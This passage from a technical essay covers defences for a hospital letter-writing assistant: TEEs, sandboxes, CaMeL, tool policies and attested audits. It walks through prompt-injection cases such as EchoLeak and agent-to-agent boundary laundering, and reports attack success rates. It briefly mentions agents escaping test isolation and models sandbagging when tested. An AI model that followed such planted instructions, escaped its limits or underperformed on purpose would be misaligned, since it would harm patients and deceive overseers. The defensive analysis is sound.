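| Sealed service without history | Not detectable | Only the user | User can only try again | Only from the user's own copy | Needs a stated exception |
| Metadata alone | Unusual volume or timing | Nobody at the provider | Little evidence for either side | Who and when, but not what | Little usable evidence |
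| CORDE, added to another design | Depends on the other design | User, plus each declared recipient | User can prove what left | Possible inside the TEE | Report appears in the log |

Appeals will be common even with a good detector. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of honest accounts a day, 500 such accounts produce one false alarm daily. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had not explained how PSP would handle false positives. OpenAI says customers can investigate using information in their own systems and may share relevant material to appeal. For a hospital, that could mean sending patients' letters to OpenAI to clear a doctor. It is better for the hospital's security officer to read the letters and report only the conclusion. If OpenAI needs more, the hospital can send redacted copies of a few letters. Because the TEE signs every draft,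 an auditor who is allowed to see the originals can confirm that nobody swapped them for harmless ones.

Gogia observes that ZDR doesn't remove the work of forensic investigation but moves it to the customer. A small hospital may have no one who can do it. The café experiment suggests that an AI agent could help. After the user reported the leak without revealing the secret, the provider started a second agent in the TEE, which read the saved conversation and wrote a report. The report correctly identified the web page's instruction as the cause and left out the secret, and the service declared the report before sending it. This was a single demonstration, and the investigating agent has to read the same text that misled the first one, so a cleverer attacker could write instructions for both.

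Legal duties can override the promise that nobody reads anything. OpenAI states in a footnote that US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review, even for customers with ZDR. A hospital has innocent reasons to hold photographs of undressed children, such as in a burns unit, and a classifier could mistake one for abuse. The assistant needs only text, so the company can refuse all images. Other reporting duties differ between countries, and the contract should list every case in which a person may see content. A law that forbids telling people they have been reported would also conflict with a log they can read, which is another reason to give the log to the hospital's security officer and not to each employee.

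The hospital is allowed to read its own patients' letters, which makes its problem easier than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. It can store the transcripts itself under its own keys and let a scanner in the TEE compare each account with others on the same ward. The security officer should get the full alert, and the company should get one signal per account per day, at a fixed time. The company can use these signals to look for a thief who uses stolen logins at several hospitals. If the thief sends one forged letter from each of five hospitals, no account will show a pattern, and the first warning will probably come from a pharmacist who calls to ask about a prescription.

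## Limiting what an agent can do

A safety signal may arrive after the assistant has mailed a letter, when it is too late to call the letter back, so the company has to limit what the assistant can do in the first place. A sandbox can protect the outside world from the program, for example by blocking access to files and the network. A TEE does not help with this, because it protects the program inside it from the host. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) calls the TEE's protection "reverse sandboxing".

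An agent that holds credentials needs both a trusted execution environment (TEE) and a sandbox. Without a TEE, an administrator at the cloud operator could copy the credentials from memory. Even on an attested machine with intact encryption, a misled agent could misuse them if it isn't sandboxed. Forough and colleagues cite a test in which over 75% of hostile commands ran successfully on agents without runtime isolation. In 2026, more than one AI developer disclosed that its agents had reached the systems of outside organisations during tests that should have kept them isolated.

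A sandbox alone is not enough, because it restricts the kinds of access an agent has, not the purpose of each action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still send confidential data in a plausible message.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. An outsider sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The instructions make Copilot put confidential data into its answer in a form that the application sends to an outside server, without the employee clicking on anything.

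Microsoft had three defences against this. A classifier screened for injected instructions, but the email read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed outside links from answers, but missed one way of writing them. The application contacted only approved addresses, but one belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request elsewhere.

The exploit worked without breaking a login because Copilot had permission to read the email and the files, the application had permission to contact the Microsoft service, and that service had permission to contact the internet. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no attacks on customers.

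Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own. A designer who listed only the assistant's tools would have missed the route the data took. The list should also include whatever other programs do automatically with the assistant's output, such as loading an image or previewing a link. The hospital can avoid this route by sending its letters as plain text.

### Fewer tools and narrower credentials

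The easiest control is to leave out tools the agent does not need. The hospital assistant only has to read one patient's record, search the guidelines, return a draft and send a letter. A web browser or a tool that runs commands might be convenient for the company's developers, but with either one, a hidden instruction could cause harm in many more ways.

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, measured how the risk grows with the number of tools. They connected agents through MCP to tool servers, one of which an attacker controlled. Attacks succeeded in 47.8% of cases with only that server connected and in 78.3% with five connected, because the malicious server could influence how the agent used the other four. The agents ran on models from 2024, so current rates may be lower, but leaving a server unconnected prevents it from misleading the agent, whichever model the agent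 uses.

The company can also limit the agent through the design of each tool. An ordinary mail tool lets the model fill in the recipient, copies and attachments. The company could instead build a tool that accepts only the number of an approved letter and looks up the address itself. Text in a referral letter then could not make the model enter a different address, add copies or attach files.

Credentials should be just as narrow, like the short-lived permit that spares the assistant the mail password. After the doctor approves a letter, the hospital's client could sign

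permit = Sign(patient number, recipient, hash of letter, expiry time, serial number).

The hospital's mail server checks the signature and the time, compares the letter with the hash, and accepts each serial number only once. Someone who stole the permit could use it only to send the approved letter to the approved doctor.

A similar permit can let the assistant read only one patient's record, for ten minutes. If the assistant instead had a general login to a system with 40,000 patients, one hidden instruction could expose any patient's record.

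Forough and colleagues place an agent's credentials inside the attested boundary, which protects them from the operator. Keeping them away from the model as well is safer still. A separate program in the TEE can attach the credentials after the model has made its request, so that they never appear in text the model could repeat.

### CaMeL

The controls above limit what a misled agent can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, is designed to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. It builds on a proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model selects which tools to use and is never given untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that cannot use tools.

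The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes its plan as a short program. When a doctor asks for a discharge letter, the program might look like this:

```
record = read_record(patient)
doctor = registered_doctor(patient)
letter = quarantined_model("Draft a discharge letter", record)
send_mail(to=doctor, text=letter)
```

An ordinary software interpreter runs the program line by line. At the third line, it gives the record to the quarantined model and stores the reply under the name "letter". The privileged model never reads the reply. If a referral letter in the record contains an instruction to send a copy to an outsider, it may mislead the quarantined model into writing a strange letter, but the program still contains only one command to send mail.

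*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, but cannot add one.

A fixed plan can still do harm if an attacker controls the data in it. Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to send the letter "to the colleague named in the referral". The plan then takes the address from the referral letter, where an outsider may have put his own. CaMeL addresses this with capabilities, which are labels that record where each value came from and who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits all their restrictions. For a letter based on a record and a guideline, this gives

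readers(letter) = readers(record) ∩ readers(guideline).

If only the hospital's staff and the registered doctor may read the record, only they may read the letter, even if the guideline is public. Before the interpreter sends anything, a policy checks that the recipient is a permitted reader, so the interpreter will not send the letter to the outsider.

Information can also leak through the choice of actions. If a program requests one appointment for each psychiatric visit in the record, an observer can learn the number of visits by counting the requests, although no single request contains it. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting or combining these repeated calls. CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks how data influence the program's choices as well as the values it passes on.

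### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking and travel planning while reading data that sometimes contains injected instructions. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the benchmark's tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

The design also does not suit some requests. If a user writes "do everything on my to-do list", the privileged model must read the list to plan the actions, but it is not allowed to see that kind of text.

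CaMeL also takes longer because it needs two models. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take over ten seconds at GPT-4's speed. They report that reusing plans and reading structured data with ordinary programs can halve the time, but this figure is from their own unpublished tests. Someone has to write and maintain a policy for every tool, which becomes hard in an organisation with hundreds of tools.

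Tallam and Miller also object that CaMeL trusts the user's request. A doctor who pastes a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request gives the stranger's words the same authority as his own. They propose screening requests first, but a screen can make mistakes like any other detector.

The hospital can avoid most of these drawbacks because the plan for a discharge letter is always the same. The company's programmers can write and review the four lines once, so the service needs no privileged model. The doctor picks a patient and a template on a form that has no field where a stranger's paragraph could be entered. This makes the assistant less flexible, but it needs little flexibility for this task.

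### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but many systems use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and gave it the task "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed a summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outside address.

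The coordinator and the database agent followed their plans correctly, but the coordinator inserted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction, including the planted text, as a trusted request from its user and planned an additional email to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data become trusted when they pass from one agent to another. They argue that, under mild assumptions, control-flow integrity fails in any such system with more than one agent and a tool with untrusted output.

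The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, uses separate channels for instructions and data. The notification agent's planner receives "Send the attached text to Julie" but cannot read the attached text. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Agents completed fewer tasks with the extra protection, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. Ilia Shumailov, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on CaMeL.

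An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the small gap between 0.2% and zero. If the hospital's service used one agent to write letters and another to mail them, the first agent should pass the letter as an attachment and never as part of an instruction.

### Trained resistance and detectors

Most products rely on simpler defences. Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, or add detectors that remove suspicious text before the model reads it. Both can look almost perfect on fixed tests. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 935 existing attacks with injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without added defences, and attributes this to the model's training.

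Attackers can also plant false data instead of instructions, and in the same study these attacks succeeded in up to 50% of cases. In the hospital's case, the false data could be a line in a referral letter giving a new address for the patient's family doctor. A model that ignores instructions in the letter might still use the address, because the line doesn't tell it to do anything. CaMeL's strict mode reduced the success rate to 0%, but *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* warns that complete policies are much harder to write for real systems.

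Attackers can also adapt. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against an automated attacker that sees only whether its attempts succeed and gets six rounds to improve them. These are some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injected text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
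| ProtectAI | Detects injected text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls to the user's task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A buyer who saw only the fixed test would choose PIGuard, but it let through more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the agent needed, which reduced the number of tasks it completed by a quarter to a half on every model. DRIFT performed better, although it relies partly on a language model to check instructions, and an attacker can fool that model.

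How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the underlying model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases without any defence, so a detector tested on that model would look effective even if it blocked nothing.

Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also lowered task completion the most on four of the five models. ROPE, which like CaMeL tracks where data come from, lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points. Ma also led the work on ROPE, so an independent test would be welcome.

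The attacker in this study was fairly weak. Ma and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues, who assumed an attacker with access to the model's weights, ample computing power and full knowledge of the defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. Claims of complete protection deserve particular care. Gupta (2025), in *Can AI Keep a Secret?*, claims to make injection mathematically impossible, but tested the method only on 346 fixed prompts.

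Vague requests make attacks harder for every detector to catch. When the user leaves the choice of action to a document, an attacker's text can pass for an ordinary item on a list. On GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases for requests of this kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more specific kinds. A form with a fixed task also helps here.

### One per cent, a hundred times

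Suppose the company combines a well-trained model with a good detector, and a hidden instruction succeeds only 1% of the time. An outsider who sends 100 referral letters, each an independent attempt, succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

The same formula gives the following chances for other rates, including the 0.2% and 28% measured in the tests above:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
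|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 28% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who sends the same text a hundred times may fail every time for the same reason, and one who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. A benchmark average can also hide large differences between attacks. A 1% success rate could mean that every attack works occasionally, or that one attack in a hundred works every time. An attacker who finds an attack that always works can keep using it.

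The expected damage depends on the number of attempts, their success rate and how much each success exposes. If an attacker makes n attempts, each with probability p of success, and each success exposes h records, the expected number of exposures is n · p · h. With 100 attempts, a 1% success rate and a login that can reach 40,000 records, that is up to 40,000. A better detector that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces it to 4,000. Replacing the login with a permit for a single record reduces it to one, even with the original detector.

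If a program outside the model also enforces a rule that letters go only to the patient's registered doctor, the mail tool won't send the outsider a record, whether he misleads the assistant in 1% of attempts or in all of them. The worst remaining result by this route is a wrong or unwanted letter to a doctor who is entitled to the patient's information. That can still hurt a patient, so the checks on doses remain necessary.

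The rule would not help if the outsider had broken into the doctor's mailbox, or if a clerk had registered a false address. These problems are more familiar, and the hospital can guard against them by securing the register and confirming changes of address by phone.

### Checking calls outside the model

Omega, the agent runtime that Bodea and colleagues built for confidential virtual machines, enforces such rules. Agents run at a low privilege level inside the virtual machine and have no direct access to the network. To call a tool or another agent, they send a request to an orchestrator that runs at a higher privilege level. The orchestrator checks the request against a written policy and either forwards it or returns an error.

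A policy can restrict the tool, the server, the arguments and the number of calls, and can require a person's approval. Omega rejects any tool that the policy does not mention. For the hospital's mail tool, the rule might be

send ⇔ recipient = registered doctor ∧ letter = approved letter ∧ earlier sends = 0.

The last condition stops a misled assistant from sending the same letter a thousand times.

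As with the output filters, running this check in a TEE keeps the cloud operator from switching it off unnoticed. Omega includes a measurement of the policy in its attestation, so the hospital can confirm which rules were in force when the assistant handled a letter. It also keeps a tamper-evident log of requests and decisions.

Bodea and colleagues tested the policies on five kinds of attack with the open-weight model GPT OSS 120B. Attacks succeeded between 90% and 100% of the time without a policy and never succeeded with one. But they wrote the policies themselves for attacks they already knew, so the result shows that Omega enforces its rules, not that a designer will think of the right rules in advance. For one kind of attack, the 0% success rate also depends on a person refusing the request.

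The prototype also lacked the design's trusted boot process and its separation between privilege levels, so the tests did not cover the parts meant to stop an agent from attacking the orchestrator. Each policy check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 1.7 seconds for the model's reply.

Blocking an attack doesn't complete the task. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of requests under normal conditions, but for 71.2% when its input contained a malicious prompt. The policy raised the 71.2% to 81%, because the error messages sometimes led the model to try something else. The hospital therefore needs a procedure for letters the assistant fails to send.

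### Authenticating the tools

An agent also has to identify the tool server it connects to. Under MCP, servers declare their own capabilities, and nobody verifies these declarations. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told users to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity.

The AttestMCP proposal requires each server to hold a signed certificate that lists what it may do. Each message carries a code that shows which server sent it and whether anyone changed it on the way. Text from a server carries a tag so that the agent's software does not mistake it for the user's. Data may move from one server to another only if the user agrees.

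AttestMCP's certificates identify a server and its permissions, but not the software it runs. Despite the name, AttestMCP does not use TEEs, and an operator who can read the server's memory can copy its keys. A hospital that lists the operator as an adversary should combine the certificates with hardware attestation of the server.

In tests on 847 attack scenarios, AttestMCP reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from hostile text that a legitimate server had retrieved. Maloyan and Namiot did not test attacks aimed at AttestMCP itself.

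AttestMCP reportedly cut the success rate of attacks that spread between servers from 61.3% to 8.7%, but the lower figure may not reflect its default setting, which is to ask the user. In a separate comparison of isolation levels, asking the user left a success rate of 31.7%. Only a complete ban on moving data between servers reached 8.7%, and agents then completed 61.8% of their tasks instead of 94.2%. A buyer should ask which setting produced the reported 8.7%.

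A strict ban would disrupt a general office assistant more than the hospital's assistant, which needs only one fixed path from the record to the mail tool. The company can allow that path and block all others.

### Network destinations

A list of permitted destinations blocks leaks that bypass the tools, and it should be as short as possible. The hospital's assistant needs to reach only the hospital's record system and mail server, the key service and the attestation service. EchoLeak shows that each entry also needs checking, because permitting a service that forwards requests to arbitrary addresses effectively permits the whole internet.

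Where the list applies also matters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hostile email could make the agent send data from a user's inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer might not have seen it on its own network.

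The hospital's firewall would not detect a request from a rented machine either. The filter should therefore run in the TEE, at a higher privilege level than the agent, and the hospital can check what data left by reading a record such as CORDE's. The cloud operator can add its own filter outside the TEE. This filter cannot read the encrypted traffic, but it can block connections to addresses that aren't on the list.

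### Approval and reversal

Some actions should require a person's approval even if they satisfy every rule. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels. An agent may read harmless data after a basic check. It must ask for a simple confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change something in the user's own environment, and it needs stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. For the hospital, the three levels could be searching the guidelines, saving a draft and mailing a letter.

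People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that their results assume attentive users. Attackers may also mislead users about what they are approving. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, discusses how malicious tool descriptions lead to unauthorised actions despite approval checks.

A doctor has to read and approve every discharge letter anyway, so the service should ask about the recipient only when the recipient is unusual. At 100,000 letters a day across 200 hospitals, each hospital sends about 500. If we assume that 1% of them go to someone other than the registered doctor, staff at each hospital would confirm about five addresses a day, which leaves time to look each one up.

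The hospital's client should build the approval screen from the register and the letter. If the assistant described its planned action instead, a hidden instruction could change both the action and the description. The approval must also apply to the exact text the doctor read, which the hash in the permit ensures.

Mistakes will still get through, so the hospital should make actions reversible where it can. It can hold approved letters for 30 minutes before sending them, so that a doctor has time to notice the wrong Maria Schmidt. This delay suits routine letters, but urgent ones need a bypass that only a person can use. The hospital can also keep the letter on its own server and send the family doctor a link that requires a login, so that staff can withdraw the letter until somebody opens it. In the record system, the assistant should add new versions and never overwrite or delete old ones.

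None of this can undo a disclosure once somebody has read the letter, so the hospital should apply its strictest rules to outgoing data and can apply looser ones to drafts.

### False answers from genuine tools

An attested tool, like an attested model, can still return false or hostile content, as Forough and colleagues stress. The hospital's drug database might run exactly the software the auditor approved and still contain a wrong maximum dose.

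The recipient rule has the same weakness, because it relies on the register of family doctors. If someone has changed a doctor's address in it, the attested lookup service returns the false address, the orchestrator finds that the recipient matches the register, and the mail server accepts the permit. The hospital could have the client compare each address with the one on the patient's previous letter and hold the new letter if they differ. This check wouldn't protect a patient who has never had a letter.

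CaMeL has a related gap because it controls actions but not the wording of a letter. Tallam and Miller give the example of a summary that repeats a hidden instruction to a human reader, who then follows it. Similarly, a discharge letter could reach the right doctor but contain a planted sentence asking him to send the patient's test results to a new address. The doctor has good reason to trust a letter from the hospital, and the hospital's rules don't apply to what he does next.

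## Joining the controls, testing the whole and keeping it valid

The company might approve an adapter, a filter and a rule for the mail tool separately, and then run a combination that nobody has tested. An engineer might also test one adapter and install another. To prevent these mistakes, the company needs a record of which parts belong together, which tests they passed as a set, and who approved them.

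### The release record

For the hospital assistant, the record starts with one hash for the whole configuration:

C = H(image ‖ base model ‖ adapter ‖ letter template ‖ filters ‖ tool rules ‖ guideline rules),

where each item is itself a file's hash. C can't include test results, because a test needs a finished configuration to run on. Instead, each tester signs a statement that contains C, the version of the test and the result. The company and the hospital's auditor then sign C together with these statements, and this bundle is the release record. If someone changes a single filter threshold, C changes and the old statements no longer apply.

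A gate can enforce this before each release. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), the build system, the code-review system and the security scanner each sign a separate statement with an expiry time and the identifier of one deployment request. The gate rejects the request if a statement is missing, has expired or belongs to another request. The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) can also quarantine a file. The company could quarantine an adapter that has a valid signature but an incomplete history, then test it on fictional patients while keeping it away from hospitals.

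At start-up, the loader in the TEE hashes the files it received and adds the hashes to the attestation, which already covers the image. The key service computes C and releases the adapter's key only if C has a current release record. The adapter is still encrypted at this point, so the record must contain the hash of the encrypted file.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent with a fixed set of tools can include the whole set in its initial measurement. Rules that a service creates while running are harder to cover. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a TEE-based test environment that writes new rules for every user request, including which system calls (requests to the operating system) the agent may make. The Intel attestation covers the machine's state at launch, so it can't show that the machine installed the system-call filter for a particular request.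 Duddu and colleagues leave fixing this to future work. The hospital's assistant can avoid the problem by using the same rules for every letter.

### Which updates make old evidence void

*Composable Attestation* (2026) proposes separate proofs that can be combined into one proof covering a system's environment, hardware, model and software libraries. After updating a library, the company would need a new proof only for the libraries.

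Behavioural tests do not divide so neatly. A new filter might work well with the old adapter but block half the letters that a new adapter writes. The company therefore has to decide in advance which tests each change requires:

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | Work before release |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, base model or number format of the weights | All tests of letters and filters | Full test set |
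| Letter template | Tests of letters and filters | Full test set |
| Filter or threshold | The filter's error rates | Filter tests and a sample of complete letters |
| Tool rule | Tests of actions | Attacks, and ordinary letters that must still go out |
| Security patch to the image | Measurement and build comparison | New build comparison, fault tests and a short letter test |
| Guideline | Tests of letters that used it | Only the affected letters |
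| New kind of ward or record system | Error rates measured on the old notes | New sample of real letters |

The case in the last row is easy to miss because no file changes and C stays the same. An expiry date on each test statement would at least make someone look again. Security patches are urgent, so the company should agree on the short letter test with the hospital beforehand.

### Guidelines that change every day

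The release record should contain only the rules for guidelines, such as whose signature counts and which program builds the search index. If C included the hash of every guideline, one correction would void the whole record. Each day's collection of guidelines gets its own small record, with a version number, a hash, the hospital's signature and the result of a short test. The TEE includes both C and the version number when it signs a draft.

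The short test can reuse the 60,000 fictional patients from the adapter's tests. Every night, a program searches the new collection for each patient and compares the results with the previous day's. If a new warfarin guideline changes the results for 400 patients, the assistant writes those 400 letters again and the dose checker examines them. The program has to search again for all 60,000 patients because a new document can push an older one off the list of results even when the two concern different drugs.

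### Attestable Audits

A model's provider has a reason to exaggerate its test results, and it might train on the test questions if the auditor shared them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a TEE. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, publishes one overall score and signs a statement about the model and the test. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE confirms that it has loaded the model with the audited hash. It then signs the reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and the score.

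The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE for CPUs, with the model's weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summaries of news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and ToxicChat (messages from real users, some of them toxic). For comparison, they ran the 4-bit model on an ordinary CPU and a 16-bit version on a GPU.

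| | TEE, 4-bit | Ordinary CPU, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to XSum's reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference is for an ordinary CPU. The TEE costs 2.2 times as much as that CPU, or about 48 times as much as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a factor of about five on GPUs that support confidential computing, and the small losses Asad and Grunseid measured on such GPUs suggest it could be even lower. *PAL\*M* (2026) already extends this kind of attestation to work that uses both CPU and GPU.

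Speed matters to the hospital because it needs to run long tests. Writing 3,000 letters of 500 tokens each would take over nine days at the prototype's speed and about two hours at the GPU's.

A valid signature doesn't make the score meaningful. An MMLU score doesn't show whether a model copies a warfarin dose correctly. Only 1.78% of the ToxicChat prompts, or about nine in 500, were attempts to bypass the model's safety training, so all nine could succeed and the model's toxicity rate could still be below 2%. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and the paper cites evidence that language models can deliberately underperform. For the hospital, the auditor should write a secret test with fictional patients and publish a description of what it covers.

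A provider could also report selectively, by repeating an audit and publishing only the best score. Three CPU runs of the same 4-bit model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU, a spread that Schnabl and colleagues attribute to randomness in how the model picks words. Publishing only the best run would gain the provider a few points, and every signature would still be valid. The protocol also publishes an attestation when an audit starts. If that attestation goes into the same permanent log as the scores, an outsider can count the audits that started but have no published score.

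An implementer should also not copy the paper's pseudocode unchanged. According to the paper's text, the final attestation links the model and the test to the score, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the score separately.

### Evidence for a single decision

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the idea to individual decisions. A public agency uses a language model to help score research proposals. It keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. But a rejected applicant can appeal, and needs evidence that the agency followed its own rules. The paper presents a design without a prototype or measurements.

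The agency hashes the submitted file. It then converts the file to plain text, strips hidden content, lists anything suspicious and hashes the plain text. A TEE combines the text with the instructions and scoring rules and runs the model. It signs a bundle that contains the output, a timestamp, the machine's measurement, and hashes of the original file, the plain text, the full input and the output. The approved hashes are in a public log, so the agency can't change them retroactively. With the bundle, an appeals board can check that the agency evaluated the file it received, used the approved model and rules, and did not alter the scores afterwards.

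Bicakci lists five things that attestation does not guarantee:

- The model may be poor or badly calibrated.
- The scoring rules may be flawed.
- The training data may have made the model biased.
- The TEE's hardware may have undisclosed weaknesses.
- The conversion to plain text may miss a hidden instruction.

The hospital could use nearly the same list, with the letter template and guidelines in place of the scoring rules.

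The conversion also takes place outside the TEE. If the conversion program silently dropped a paragraph, the hash would still be valid, and the appeals board would notice only if it converted the original file again. Converting referral letters in a second confidential virtual machine, as suggested earlier, would help too, and the hospital should keep the originals.

Bicakci warns that an agency has a conflict of interest if it maintains its own list of approved hashes, and he prefers an independent party to keep it. The company has the same conflict, so the hospital's auditor has to sign the release record too.

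### Auditing without trusted hardware

An auditor may refuse to rely on a chip maker, for example after someone has extracted attestation keys. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for audits with zero-knowledge proofs. In its example, a bank must show that a credit score came from the approved model and approved input data. The auditor can check the bank's proof months later.

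On an Apple M4 Pro computer, proving one result took 0.7 seconds for a model with 7,800 parameters and about 7.8 seconds for each of five image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters. Scaramuzza and colleagues tested each image model once. The time hardly changed with size because the software padded all five to the same length, so the results are weak evidence about larger models. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to prove a single pass. The company could therefore use such proofs for a small classifier but not for writing letters. Any change to the weights, the calibration or the compiled model voids all earlier proofs.

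Scaramuzza and colleagues describe a "deployment integrity gap". The proof concerns the files that the company committed to, so a dishonest company could use those files for audits and a different model for its customers. One remedy is to attest the running service in a TEE, but this again requires trusting the hardware. Another is to link the hashes of every input and output in a chain, so that the auditor can pick letters at random and demand proofs for them.

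The sampling formula for the training letters applies again. If the auditor checks one letter in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of catching a switched model that wrote 1,000 letters, but only a 1% chance if the model wrote ten. The paper's cost estimate for this rate is doubtful because it comes from runs of 300 inputs, which would contain 0.3 proofs each on average. For one model, the reported cost is lower than the cost of running it without proofs, so those runs probably contained none.

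### Testing the whole system

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses. The paper recommends starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the paths that lead to it. In one attack, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions. They then used hidden instructions to make the system write a script that called those functions and, when run, sent out private user data. A test of the model alone would probably have missed this. In another product, the weak point was an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library.

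That work covers the years up to October 2024, and more recent tests examine agents' actions more closely. Duddu and colleagues cite the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as a case where agents made unauthorised tool and system calls. Their test set for privacy rules contains pairs of cases that differ only in whether the recipient is permitted and the patient or customer has consented. Such pairs are useful because a system that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks. But their simulated tools return placeholder replies, so the tests don't cover errors in real tools.

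In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's check would detect tampering with a safety filter that runs in a TEE. They changed the filter's code ten times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. But the filter, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of unsafe texts, so the company also has to test the filter's accuracy.

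Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent loaded after the measurement must not be able to run commands in the TEE, because it could then bypass the filter. A tester should load such an agent and try to run commands through it.

For the hospital assistant, the tester can place a fault at each boundary:

| Boundary | Fault | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's client and TEE | Genuine attestation with someone else's key | Client sends no record |
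| TEE and key service | Approved image in debug mode, or a withdrawn release record | No key |
| Guideline store and TEE | Last week's index with a valid signature | No draft |
| Model and filters | Filter crashes, hangs or returns nonsense | Draft stays in the TEE |
| Doctor and mail server | One digit changed after approval, or a permit used twice | Server refuses the letter |
| TEE and company | Safety signal that is one byte too long | Sending program discards it |

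The tester should then combine faults that seem harmless on their own. Suppose an outsider floods the hospital with long referral letters and the dose checker falls behind. Months ago, an engineer set the service to deliver drafts unchecked whenever the checker takes too long, because doctors had complained about delays. One of the letters gives a false dose, the assistant copies it, and the draft reaches a doctor who assumes the checker has approved it. Every component has followed its settings, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem.

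Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, and note that a repair can introduce new risks. The company should therefore add every successful attack to its test set and run the whole set on each new release.

### When to stop and when to continue

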